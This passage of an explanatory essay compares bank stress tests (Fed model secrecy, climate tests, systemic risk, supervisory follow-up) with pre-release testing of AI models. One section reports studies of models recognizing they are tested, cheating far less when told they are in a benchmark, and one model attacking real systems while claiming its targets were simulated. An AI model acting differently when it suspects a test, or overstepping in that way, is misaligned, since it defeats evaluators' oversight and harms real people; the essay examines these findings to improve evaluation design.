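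A bank that buys the safe asset always passes the test. A bank that buys the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also suffers a loss of its own, such as a fall in its share price.

Some invented numbers, based on an example in the paper, show how this works. The safe asset turns $100 into $100. Two risky investments, A and B, each turn $100 into $200 in normal times, but in a crisis A pays $80 and B pays $20. If the chance of a crisis is 20 percent, A earns the bank $76 more than the safe asset on average, and B earns it $64 more. But in a crisis, a bank holding either one would do $350 of damage to the rest of the economy, which is an average cost of $70. For society, A is therefore worth $6 more than the safe asset and B is worth $6 less.

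The regulator's imperfect model gives investment A a passing estimate 80 percent of the time and investment B 30 percent of the time. If the regulator reveals its estimate first, the bank buys any investment with a passing estimate, even B. If the bank has one chance to buy each investment, society can expect to gain $4.80 from A and lose $1.80 from B, for a net gain of $3.

If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. Suppose failing costs it $100. Investing in A then earns the bank about $41 on average (80 percent of $76, minus 20 percent of $100), but investing in B loses it about $51. The risk of failing therefore leads the bank to act on what it knows about B and buy only A, so society gains $4.80.

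If failing costs the bank $400, secrecy makes it too cautious. Even A now loses $19 on average, so the bank buys neither, and society loses a worthwhile investment. Disclosure would be better. But the regulator could also make the test easier, so that A passes 95 percent of the time and B 60 percent. The bank would then buy A and still avoid B.

| Regulator's estimate | Cost of failing | Pass mark | What the bank buys | Average gain to society |
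|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | $100 or $400 | Ordinary | A or B, whenever it would pass | $3.00 |
| Secret | $100 | Ordinary | A | $4.80 |
| Secret | $400 | Ordinary | Neither | $0 |
| Secret | $400 | Easier | A | $5.70 |

Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can choose the best pass mark, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure. But if different banks must face the same pass mark, and they differ enough in how much they lose by failing, full disclosure is better. A bank that loses only $50 by failing, for example, would avoid B under the ordinary pass mark but buy it under the easier one.

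Partial disclosure can sometimes work better than full disclosure or full secrecy. The regulator could make an announcement only when its model gives an investment a very high value. When it makes no announcement, the bank infers that the estimate is lower and becomes more careful. But after an announcement, the bank invests even if its own information suggests it shouldn't. According to the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), some disclosure may be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little harm.

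The argument for secrecy depends on the bank knowing its investments better than the regulator does. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans but doubtful for climate risk, since many banks could not say where their borrowers' buildings were. The model also leaves out one of the main benefits of publication, that critics may find errors the regulator can then correct. In favor of secrecy, Leitner and Williams point out in a summary for Duke University (2020) that publishing even a few example portfolios could lead many banks to buy the same assets.

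### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only in broad terms. From 2019 it disclosed some equations and illustrated the models with hypothetical loan portfolios, but large banks wanted it to disclose much more.

They complained that a secret model can change a bank's capital requirement in ways the bank can neither predict nor challenge. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that outsiders need to see the modeling assumptions because different assumptions can produce quite different results. Guynn (2019) adds the constitutional argument that openness matters even more at the Federal Reserve because voters do not elect its officials, whereas they can remove a president or member of Congress who hides too much. In 2024 the dispute reached the courts, in a lawsuit whose plaintiffs blamed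 opaque models for volatile results, according to Hintze (2026).

The economics blog Money and Banking, in *Transparent stress tests?*, had opposed an earlier legal challenge of this kind, arguing that the proposed transparency would make the tests much less effective and another crisis more likely. Governor Michael Barr similarly argued in 2025 that banks would adapt to published models and that long public consultations would make it harder to update the test as risks change. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the model for their stress test and then never updated it, which supports Barr's second point.

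On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 test. It also proposed to seek comment regularly, on each year's scenarios and on any major change to the models, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

The final scenarios, released in February 2026, were "substantially similar" to the proposed ones, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The Federal Reserve decided to leave the banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in June's test than in any year since the 2020 reform.

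That mild result is weak evidence of gaming. Capital requirements were frozen, so the banks had little to gain right away from a better score, and a milder scenario or safer loans could also have produced the result. If banks shifted over several years into loans whose risk the published models underestimate, that would be better evidence.

The Federal Reserve Board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will now ask for comments on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 percentage points in one year's test and 4 in the next, the average decline is 3. Averaging reduces the volatility of results, so it would have met part of the banks' complaint even if the models had stayed secret.

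A supervisor can publish a scenario fairly safely if the test covers loans that banks held on an earlier date, as in the Bank of England's climate exercise. Publishing a model is riskier, because the supervisor may use it for years and banks can adjust their lending in the meantime.

### Why the climate tests were open

The ECB published the method for its 2022 climate test in October 2021, months before banks submitted their projections. The banks also received the scenarios in advance. This is necessary in any constrained bottom-up test, because banks calculate their own losses and can't do so for a scenario they haven't seen.

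Openness also suited the ECB's aim of helping banks learn, and with no capital at stake they had little reason to game the test.

The climate exercises suggest that governments could be quite open about the scenarios in the first AI stress tests, if they run them as exploratory exercises. Developers would learn which records to keep, and critics could point out unrealistic assumptions. Once a bad result can delay a release, developers will have a much stronger reason to prepare only for the test, and the climate exercises offer little evidence of how they would respond.

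### Developers who train toward the test

A bank has to change its loans or its calculations to get a better score, but a developer can train a model on the published scenarios until the model passes. The developer can also train on them by accident if they end up in the text it collects from the internet.

Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 published scenarios, and after more training it fails none. An outside party could check whether the model has improved in general by giving it 100 similar scenarios that the developer has never seen. If it fails 1, the training has probably fixed most of the problem, but if it fails 9, the model has mostly learned the published answers.

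Training toward a test can be useful. If a scenario involves an agent deleting shared files, the developer might train the agent to ask permission first. The testers want this, as long as the agent also asks before deleting a customer database or canceling a colleague's work.

Secrecy could make developers too cautious, as it does some banks. A developer that fears an unknown test of medical misuse might train its model to refuse any question about dangerous doses, including a nurse's. Publishing the general standard would reduce this problem. Developers also know less about their models than the bank in Leitner and Williams's analysis knows about its assets. A developer can't act on a weakness it doesn't know about, but an unseen test gives it a reason to look for weaknesses before the tester finds them.

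An outside party's right to choose the scenarios loses much of its value if that party uses the same ones every year, because by the second year the developer could have trained its next model on all of them.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has no close counterpart in a loan book. A mortgage is no less likely to default because a supervisor is examining it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison, because the company installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may come to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

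*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize tests.

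The 96 percent figure shows that the possibility of being tested occurred to the model, not that it believed it was being tested or acted differently as a result. Knowing how often the model suspects this during ordinary work would also help. If it does so in 90 percent of real tasks, it can hardly tell tests from real use, and its behavior in tests may be a good guide to its behavior in real use, but if the rate is 5 percent, it can tell them apart quite well and the tests could be misleading.

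Anthropic has tried to measure whether this awareness affects what its models do. It used an AI judge to examine information about a model's internal activity and decide whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

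*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect in a small experiment. Models were given an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, the difference between these two closely related models is large, and a tester who had studied only the older one would have missed it.

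Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks for OpenAI. In both settings, agents working on long tasks had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

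Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose substantially changed the models' success rate, and stating a false purpose changed it in the opposite direction. This may explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line also revealed that the benchmark was about the agent's behavior. A model can apparently use information about what the testers want, and it can also do badly because it has inferred the wrong purpose.

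### From the test to real use

Testers usually infer that a model will fail about as often in real use as it did in the test, provided the conditions are similar. Evaluation awareness makes this inference harder to justify, because the model's belief that it is being tested is one of those conditions and may be absent in real use.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs. If it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, only the other 40 runs are direct evidence of how it behaves then, and the upper limit rises to about 7.5 percent, 25 times higher. Even that may be too optimistic, because those 40 runs were probably simpler than the rest.

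A bad result is harder to dismiss. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during the AISI hacking exercise in July, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

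That seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. A bad result therefore shows that the model can behave dangerously under some realistic beliefs, but not how often it will. Hsu and Arnesen's findings are a reason not to use the failure rate from such a test as a forecast.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

A tester could publish the kind of scenario but not the particular instances. For example, it might announce that monitoring will fail for one month to one year while skilled attackers become more active. The developer could then hire staff and improve its logs, and critics could argue that a year is too short. Only the tester would know which part of the monitoring fails, for how long, and which requests the attackers send.

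After the test, the tester could publish the instances and stop using them. Critics could still find errors, though too late to prevent the first mistaken result. For scenarios about biological weapons, the tester could instead show the details to a few cleared reviewers. Withholding the instances from developers before the test would make it harder to train toward them, but would do much less about evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize an unfamiliar scenario as a test from the same signs it recognized in earlier ones.

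Fresh scenarios in each round have a similar strength and the same gap. They also make results harder to compare over time. If one year's model fails 6 percent of scenarios and the next year's fails 3 percent, the new scenarios may simply be easier. A tester can check this by running the old model on the new scenarios. If it also fails 3 percent, the apparent improvement came from easier scenarios.

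Tests built from real use are the best of these remedies for evaluation awareness. When a tester replays real conversations or closely copies the tools an agent normally uses, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. But a stress test requires adverse conditions, which are unusual by definition. An agent that finds an unguarded password and an open route to a hospital's records may reasonably infer that it is being tested, even if every detail is realistic.

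The tester can sometimes avoid this by placing the adverse event where the model would not normally see it. A monitoring failure, for example, doesn't have to appear in the model's instructions. The tester can give the model ordinary tasks, record what it does, and work out how much harm would have gone unnoticed with the monitor off. This doesn't work for scenarios where the model itself must respond to something strange, such as a sudden change in its permissions.

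For those scenarios, the tester can at least measure how much test awareness affects the result by running the same scenario with and without an obvious sign of a test. A large difference would be a reason not to rely on the result. A small difference would be only moderately reassuring, because the model may have behaved as if it were being tested in both versions.

The most direct check is to compare test results with behavior after release, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to do. The comparison comes too late for the released model, but it can help testers interpret the next model's results. If peralice's figures are even roughly right, though, what testers learn from one model could be out of date by the next version, so they would have to repeat the comparison for every model.

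Evaluation awareness also matters less for the parts of a stress test that measure people. Whether a response team can handle 80 cases a day doesn't depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. But the staff may work harder in a drill they know about, so an outside party should arrange the drill with the company's managers without telling the people on duty when it will start.

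## Testing one firm or the whole system

A drill that shows whether one developer's staff can handle 80 cases a day can't show what would happen if the same flaw appeared at several developers, or at thousands of their customers, in the same week. Bank supervisors have a similar problem. Banks that each pass a stress test can still fail together, because they own the same assets, lend to one another and react to bad news in the same way.

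### How three healthy banks can fail together

Suppose three banks have €6 billion of capital each, and their supervisor wants each to keep at least €4 billion. Each also owns €20 billion of bonds issued by the same energy companies. A sudden rise in the carbon price costs every bank €1 billion in bad loans, leaving it with €5 billion of capital. Nervous depositors then withdraw money, and a bank sells €5 billion of the bonds to pay them. Each sale of that size lowers the bond price by 3 percent, and for simplicity all the bonds trade at the final price.

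| Banks that sell | Fall in bond price | Each seller's loss on its bonds | Each seller's remaining capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | €0.6 billion | €4.4 billion |
| All three | 9% | €1.8 billion | €3.2 billion |

A supervisor who tested each bank separately would pass all three, even after allowing for the effect of a bank's own sales on the price. In the crisis, however, all three miss the €4 billion mark. The test would give the wrong answer even if every bank's data were accurate, because it leaves out what the other banks own and what they will do. Some banks' plans in the ECB's 2026 exercise also left this out.

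### Losses that spread from bank to bank

Battiston, Mandel and colleagues (2017) applied this thinking to climate policy in *A climate stress-test of the financial system*. They started with the sectors they expected climate policy to affect most: fossil fuels, utilities, energy-intensive industry, housing and transport. Then they worked out who owned shares in companies in these sectors and how much large euro area banks had lent to those companies.

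Shares in fossil fuel companies made up no more than about an eighth of any type of investor's share portfolio, but shares in all five groups made up more than a third. A test limited to oil and coal would therefore miss most of the exposure. The banks' loans to the five groups were about as large as the banks' entire capital. This doesn't mean that the banks would fail, because most such loans would survive even a harsh climate policy.

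Battiston and colleagues separated first-round losses, which a bank suffers on its own holdings, from second-round losses, which it suffers because other financial firms have become weaker. In their method, a bank that loses part of its capital becomes a riskier borrower, so the banks that lent to it write down those loans.

Suppose bank A has €10 billion of capital and loses €3 billion, or 30 percent, on energy shares. Bank B has lent A €2 billion. In the simplest version of the method, B writes that loan down by 30 percent and loses €0.6 billion, which is 6 percent of its own €10 billion of capital. Bank C has lent B €2 billion, so it writes that loan down by 6 percent and loses €0.12 billion. Neither B nor C owns any energy shares, so a test of either bank alone would show no loss.

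This rule is severe because a bank with 70 percent of its capital left will probably still repay its debts in full. The researchers also had to estimate the loans between individual banks from each bank's totals, since most of the details are confidential. A supervisor that can demand those details could run the same calculation with better data.

### The whole European financial sector

European authorities published a much larger exercise, the *Fit-for-55 climate scenario analysis*, in November 2024. It tested the EU's 2030 emissions plan across 110 banks, more than 2,000 insurers, more than 600 pension funds and about 22,000 investment funds. The authorities calculated the results themselves, using the same scenarios for all four groups.

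In the first scenario the plan goes ahead as intended. In another, investors suddenly sell the shares and bonds of high-carbon companies. The harshest scenario adds a recession to that sell-off.

The sell-off alone caused first-round losses of about 5 to 7 percent of the exposures examined, depending on the type of firm. With the recession, the losses ranged from about 11 percent to more than 20 percent. The authorities then estimated how these losses would spread. When a fund loses value, its investors may withdraw money, so the fund has to sell securities. The sales lower prices, which hurts banks and insurers that own the same securities. Insurers and pension funds also own shares in the funds. These second-round effects increased the losses.

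The authorities concluded that the transition alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability but could do more damage combined with a recession. The split between first-round and second-round losses depends partly on how they are defined. A scenario in which all investors sell at once already includes a common reaction, so its first-round figures include some losses that would be second-round in the three-bank example.

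### When many deployments depend on one model

AI deployments can share a weakness more completely than banks, which may own some of the same bonds. Two hospitals that use the same version of a model share any flaw in it.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any month, and a national team of engineers can help up to 10 hospitals a month. If the failures have separate causes, an average of one system fails each month, and the team will almost never be overwhelmed. Now suppose all 100 systems rely on one model, and the only cause of failure is a flaw that would disable them all. Each month there is still a 1 percent chance of failure, but it would hit all 100 hospitals at once, and the team could help only 10 of them that month.

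| Cause of the failures | Average failures a month | Chance that more than 10 hospitals fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each hospital | 1 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Half the risk separate, half shared | 1 | About 1 in 200 |
| Entirely shared | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The harm formula uses only averages, so it would give the same expected harm in all three cases. A pre-release test could measure the 1 percent correctly without showing whether the government needs engineers for 10 hospitals or for 100.

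Using several models protects the system only if each model serves a group of users small enough for the team to help. If half the hospitals switch to a second model with its own independent flaws, the chance that all 100 fail in the same month drops to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least 50 fail rises to almost 2 percent, and 50 failures would also overwhelm the team. With 20 independent models serving five hospitals each, the team would be overwhelmed only if three or more models failed in the same month, a chance of about 1 in 1,000. But there are too few frontier developers to divide the market that finely.

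Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, reach a stricter conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show mathematically that adding more agents built on the same model never dilutes the risk they share. They also argue that monitoring can't remove the part of this risk that comes from irreversible actions, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their argument assumes that no reviewer can stop the irreversible action in time. This is realistic for publishing stolen data, which takes seconds, but not for a payment that a bank can hold overnight. Their numbers are illustrative, so the work identifies the kind of risk to look for but doesn't measure its size.

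AI agents can also cause harm together when none of them has a flaw. Suppose customers with €4 billion in a bank let AI agents manage their deposits, and the bank keeps €2 billion in cash. A rumor spreads that the bank is in trouble, and within an hour every agent tries to withdraw its customer's money. Each agent is acting to protect its customer, but the bank runs out of cash. If the customers had taken a week to decide, the bank might have had time to borrow or to disprove the rumor.

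The Bank of England has warned about this kind of risk, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank thinks the most important financial functions have made only limited use of agents so far. In October 2026, it published a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the respondents, 46 percent had agents that could act within defined limits, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

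### A proposal modeled on bank rules

After the financial crisis, regulators supplemented their rules for individual banks with rules for the whole banking system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to do the same for frontier AI. Developers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of misbehavior to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response plan already agreed. The riskiest systems would also need larger buffers, in the form of more testing, more independent audits, and restrictions such as cutting a model off from a network, where a bank would hold extra capital.

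Three measurements would determine how large the buffers must be. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 would score 40. The same model in near-total isolation, with a reach score of 0.01, would score 0.8. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models, because a developer can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems.

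Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface, if the testers are equally independent. An Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure. A low score on either measure would mean a larger buffer.

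These measurements describe single models, so the clearinghouse would also add them up across companies and track how a problem could spread. Mehta lists as possible routes shared base models, cloud providers, tests, agent software and outside tools, as well as overlapping training data and staff who move between companies. A warning would follow if, for example, the same jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) worked at two companies within one reporting period.

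Mehta would tighten the buffers whenever the total compute at risk at the largest developers rose quickly, much as bank regulators can demand more capital when lending grows too fast. But Mehta's formula scores each model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous in a year, those scores would not change, even though the danger to everyone else would have grown. The formula also counts dangerous-capability findings and the pace of benchmark progress, which would catch some of the change, but fixed scales would be a safer way to detect an industry-wide rise.

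Like banks, developers would be tempted to choose favorable assumptions, for instance by scoring their models as less autonomous than they are. Mehta would require them to publish a score from a standard table next to their own, with outside audits. This would work for autonomy, which an auditor can check by listing an agent's tools and permissions. Reach is harder to check because it depends on what customers have connected to the model.

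The proposal also covers less than its title might suggest. It applies to the models developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions often appear first and regulation is lightest. Mehta leaves released products to a later phase, so the first version would not cover the 100 hospitals.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. "AI capital" is harder to verify than money, and no market continually reprices an AI developer's risk as investors do a bank's. AI changes within weeks or months, while lending booms last years. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent way to contain a misbehaving AI system once it has spread. Bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks, and the corresponding data for AI do not exist yet.

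Mehta also takes seriously the objection that official-looking ratios could give false assurance. Mehta proposes treating the measurements as estimates and checking them in exercises, such as a simulated theft from inside a company. That seems a reasonable start for the reports and the warnings about shared weaknesses, which would be useful even with crude data. It would be premature to base strict rules on the three scores, which no one has tried yet.

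### What British regulators plan to test

Britain has taken some steps toward testing how AI could disrupt a whole financial system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the Bank of England and the FCA should start running AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The committee also criticized regulators for a "wait and see" approach.

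The Bank rejected that criticism but broadly accepted the case for the tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told the committee in April that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries' authorities to simulate markets and learn when AI trading agents would all buy or sell together.

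By July the Bank was more concerned about cyberattacks, because new AI models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Governor Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank's system-wide cyber tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to failures that spread through shared technology suppliers.

Bailey also described how AI could disrupt banks without any attack. If models find many more weaknesses, banks and their suppliers will have to repair software much faster and more often, and hurried repairs can cause outages. A hundred banks that installed the same faulty repair would be in much the same position as the 100 hospitals.

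Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a plan the Bank announced in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI and examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to the disruption and restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 would test how the authorities coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. In the Bank's survey with the FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

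Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario, though the Bank had made no decision by October. The current exercise, on private markets, is only the second in which the Bank has tested the whole system instead of testing banks and insurers one by one.

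These exercises mostly test financial firms against AI rather than testing an AI model before release. AI causes the damage in them, as a flood does in a climate test. A bank that fails the 2027 test might improve its backups or find another supplier, but a developer could not use the result to judge whether its next model is safe to release. The scenario could include an attacker using a model that its developer had tested thoroughly.

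In 2026, British authorities also considered a common testing regime for the general-purpose models that banks use. This would come closer to testing the AI itself, and it would save banks from each testing the same model with limited access. But a model that handles loan applications well may still be dangerous when a hacker uses it, so a regime designed for banks could replace only part of a general test before release.

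The simulated markets may be the most useful of these projects for AI developers. In Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. A developer or an outside party could put 50 copies of an unreleased model into such a market, give them the same bad news, and see whether they sell together. Repeated tests of a single copy can't show this. The simulation would leave out the human traders and rival models found in a real market unless the tester added them.

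### Who has the data

A pre-release test of one model can show that a certain attack succeeds in 2 percent of attempts. To estimate the damage to a whole economy, the tester would also need to know how many essential services use the model, whether those services have backups, and whether the same attack works on competing models. If a hospital's backup system uses the same model through another company's software, it will fail at the same time as the main system.

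No single organization knows all this:

| What the tester needs to know | Who is most likely to know it |
|---|---|
| Which customers use a model, and how heavily | The developer, or the software company that resells the model |
| What a failure would interrupt, and whether there is a backup | Each customer |
| Which services depend on the same data centers | Cloud companies |
| Whether one attack works on several developers' models | An outside party that tests them all |

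Customers often know little about the AI they buy. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI now appears in just over half of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 percent for the systems they had built. Most relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

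A government can require some of the missing information. The British Treasury has designated four cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical suppliers to the financial system, which lets regulators oversee the resilience of their services. The regime therefore covers the data centers that many AI models depend on, but it does not yet include Anthropic or OpenAI. Regulators of hospitals or power stations would need similar information about their own sectors, because a flaw in a general-purpose model would affect all these sectors at once.

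An outside party has to choose the system-wide scenarios, even if every developer is honest. A developer can't write a realistic scenario about a flaw it shares with its competitors, because it doesn't know their customers or their weaknesses. Competitors would also be reluctant to exchange this information, and exchanging it might break competition law. Each developer could instead give it to a regulator in confidence, as banks do with their loan records.

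Some of the data can't exist before release, since nobody has used the new model yet. But many customers of the previous version will switch to the new one, so the previous version's customer list is a good first estimate of who will use the new model. The regulator could use that list to find the services that would all receive the new model in the same week, and ask some of them to wait.

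## What follows from a bad result

A regulator that finds a weakness needs some way to get it fixed. In an ordinary American bank stress test, a bad result raises the amount of capital the bank must hold. Roughly, a large bank's capital must equal 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets plus the number of percentage points its capital ratio lost in the test, with a floor of 2.5 points. (The full rule also allows for dividends and adds a surcharge for the largest banks.)

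Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and its capital ratio falls by 3.5 points in the test. It then needs a ratio of 8 percent, or $16 billion of capital. If the ratio falls by 4.5 points in the next year's test, the requirement rises to $17 billion, based on the two-year average fall of 4 points. The Federal Reserve adopted this averaging in September 2026. A bank that drops below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

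When the ECB (2022) launched its climate stress test, it said that this was "not a pass or fail exercise" and would have no direct effect on capital. The results could still affect capital indirectly, because ECB supervisors regularly score each bank's risks and management, and a poor score can lead to a higher capital requirement. Supervisors used judgment rather than a formula to factor the climate results into those scores. Each bank also received individual feedback and was expected to act on it, according to *Climate Risk Stress Test 2022* by Frank Elderson (2022), vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board.

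### Whether banks changed their lending

After the French pilot, the participating banks lent more to heavy polluters, even though they had just estimated their losses on them. In *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined 1,673 large loans to French companies from 2015 to 2023. They compared the change in lending to high emitters relative to low emitters at the participating banks with the same change at banks that had not taken part, including foreign banks that lend in France.

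By this measure, loans to high emitters grew by 38 percent, and the interest rate on them rose by about 16 basis points, or nearly $1 million a year on the average loan of $600 million. The banks seem to have decided to keep these customers but charge them more. They also became 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give a high emitter a green loan, such as one whose interest rate depends on the borrower's environmental record. Only about 10 percent of all the loans were green.

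The borrowers became much more likely to set targets for cutting emissions, and they used more renewable energy. But Fuchs and colleagues found little or no sign that their emissions grew more slowly. The cuts may still come, because replacing equipment such as a furnace takes years longer than announcing a target.

The 38 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the change. It falls to 17 percent if borrowers are ranked by emissions relative to their assets instead of by total emissions. Only nine banking groups took part, all among the largest in France, so the result could also reflect anything else that affected their lending to polluters after mid-2020.

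*Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025) found that banks in the ECB's test significantly reduced credit to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, compared with banks that did not participate. Smaller borrowers were affected more. Only the banks that had done best in the test made significant cuts, so the test seems to have had the least influence on the banks that most needed to improve.

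de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, used more than two million observations of new loans. On average, the extra interest that carbon-intensive firms paid barely changed after the test. But this average conceals two changes that offset each other. Banks moved new credit away from the more carbon-intensive of their existing customers, and they charged new customers more for being carbon-intensive. If a bank stops lending to a polluter that was paying a high rate, the polluters that remain pay less on average, even though the bank has become stricter.

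The price effect was modest. A new borrower whose carbon intensity was one standard deviation higher paid about 10 basis points more, or €1,000 a year on a loan of €1 million. de Bandt and colleagues also found no clear evidence that banks that had to project their own losses responded more than banks that completed only the lighter modules. The supervisor's attention may therefore have mattered more than the loss calculation.

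The French and euro-area results may both be right. The French study covers very large loans, often to companies that can afford to change how they produce things. A bank might support a big steelmaker through the transition and drop a small foundry, which would fit the finding that small borrowers lost more credit.

The broadest of these studies found no change in lending by the average tested bank. Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, compared 55 banks that took part in the British, French or European tests with 175 that did not. The tested banks published more about their climate risks, but the whole difference came from about half of them. These were mostly banks that already had a record on climate issues, pressure from investors, or larger climate risks.

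Banks that had become more open gave high-risk borrowers less long-term credit, and those borrowers then grew more slowly. The other tested banks shifted toward long-term loans, so some of the risk may have moved to less careful lenders without leaving the financial system.

Bischof and colleagues traced loans through about 66,700 borrowers, but more than 62,000 of them had a tested bank as a lender, so the comparison group is small. The most interesting results come from comparing tested banks with each other, but the banks that became more open might have changed their lending without any test.

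### How supervisors moved the reluctant banks

A later ECB test shows more clearly what it takes to influence lagging firms. In 2024 the ECB tested how well banks could recover from a cyberattack, again with no direct effect on capital and no published results for individual banks. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, followed 109 banks and identified "laggards" that had been spending less on security than their risks and finances would predict.

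After the ECB announced the test, the laggards increased their security spending by about 80 percent relative to the other banks. The increase was largest among laggards whose supervisors were already examining them closely, while those that received less attention changed little.

Part of the 80 percent may be a statistical effect, because a bank that spends unusually little in one period will often spend more in the next anyway. But that would not explain why closely supervised laggards responded so much more than the others. This case is also closer to AI than the lending studies, because the banks had to improve their defenses, as a developer with weak monitoring would have to.

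After its 2022 climate stress test, the ECB sent each bank a letter with deadlines, then issued binding decisions to those that missed them. Elderson (2025), in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, reports 28 such decisions after the first deadline, in March 2023. Twenty-two of them included a threat of penalties that would grow with each day of delay.

The first bank to pay a penalty was Spain's ABANCA, which the ECB charged €187,650 (ECB, 2025). In February 2026 the ECB charged Crédit Agricole €7,551,050 for being 75 days late with an adequate assessment of which climate risks mattered to it (ECB, 2026). That is about €100,000 a day, a small amount for a bank that earns billions of euros a year.

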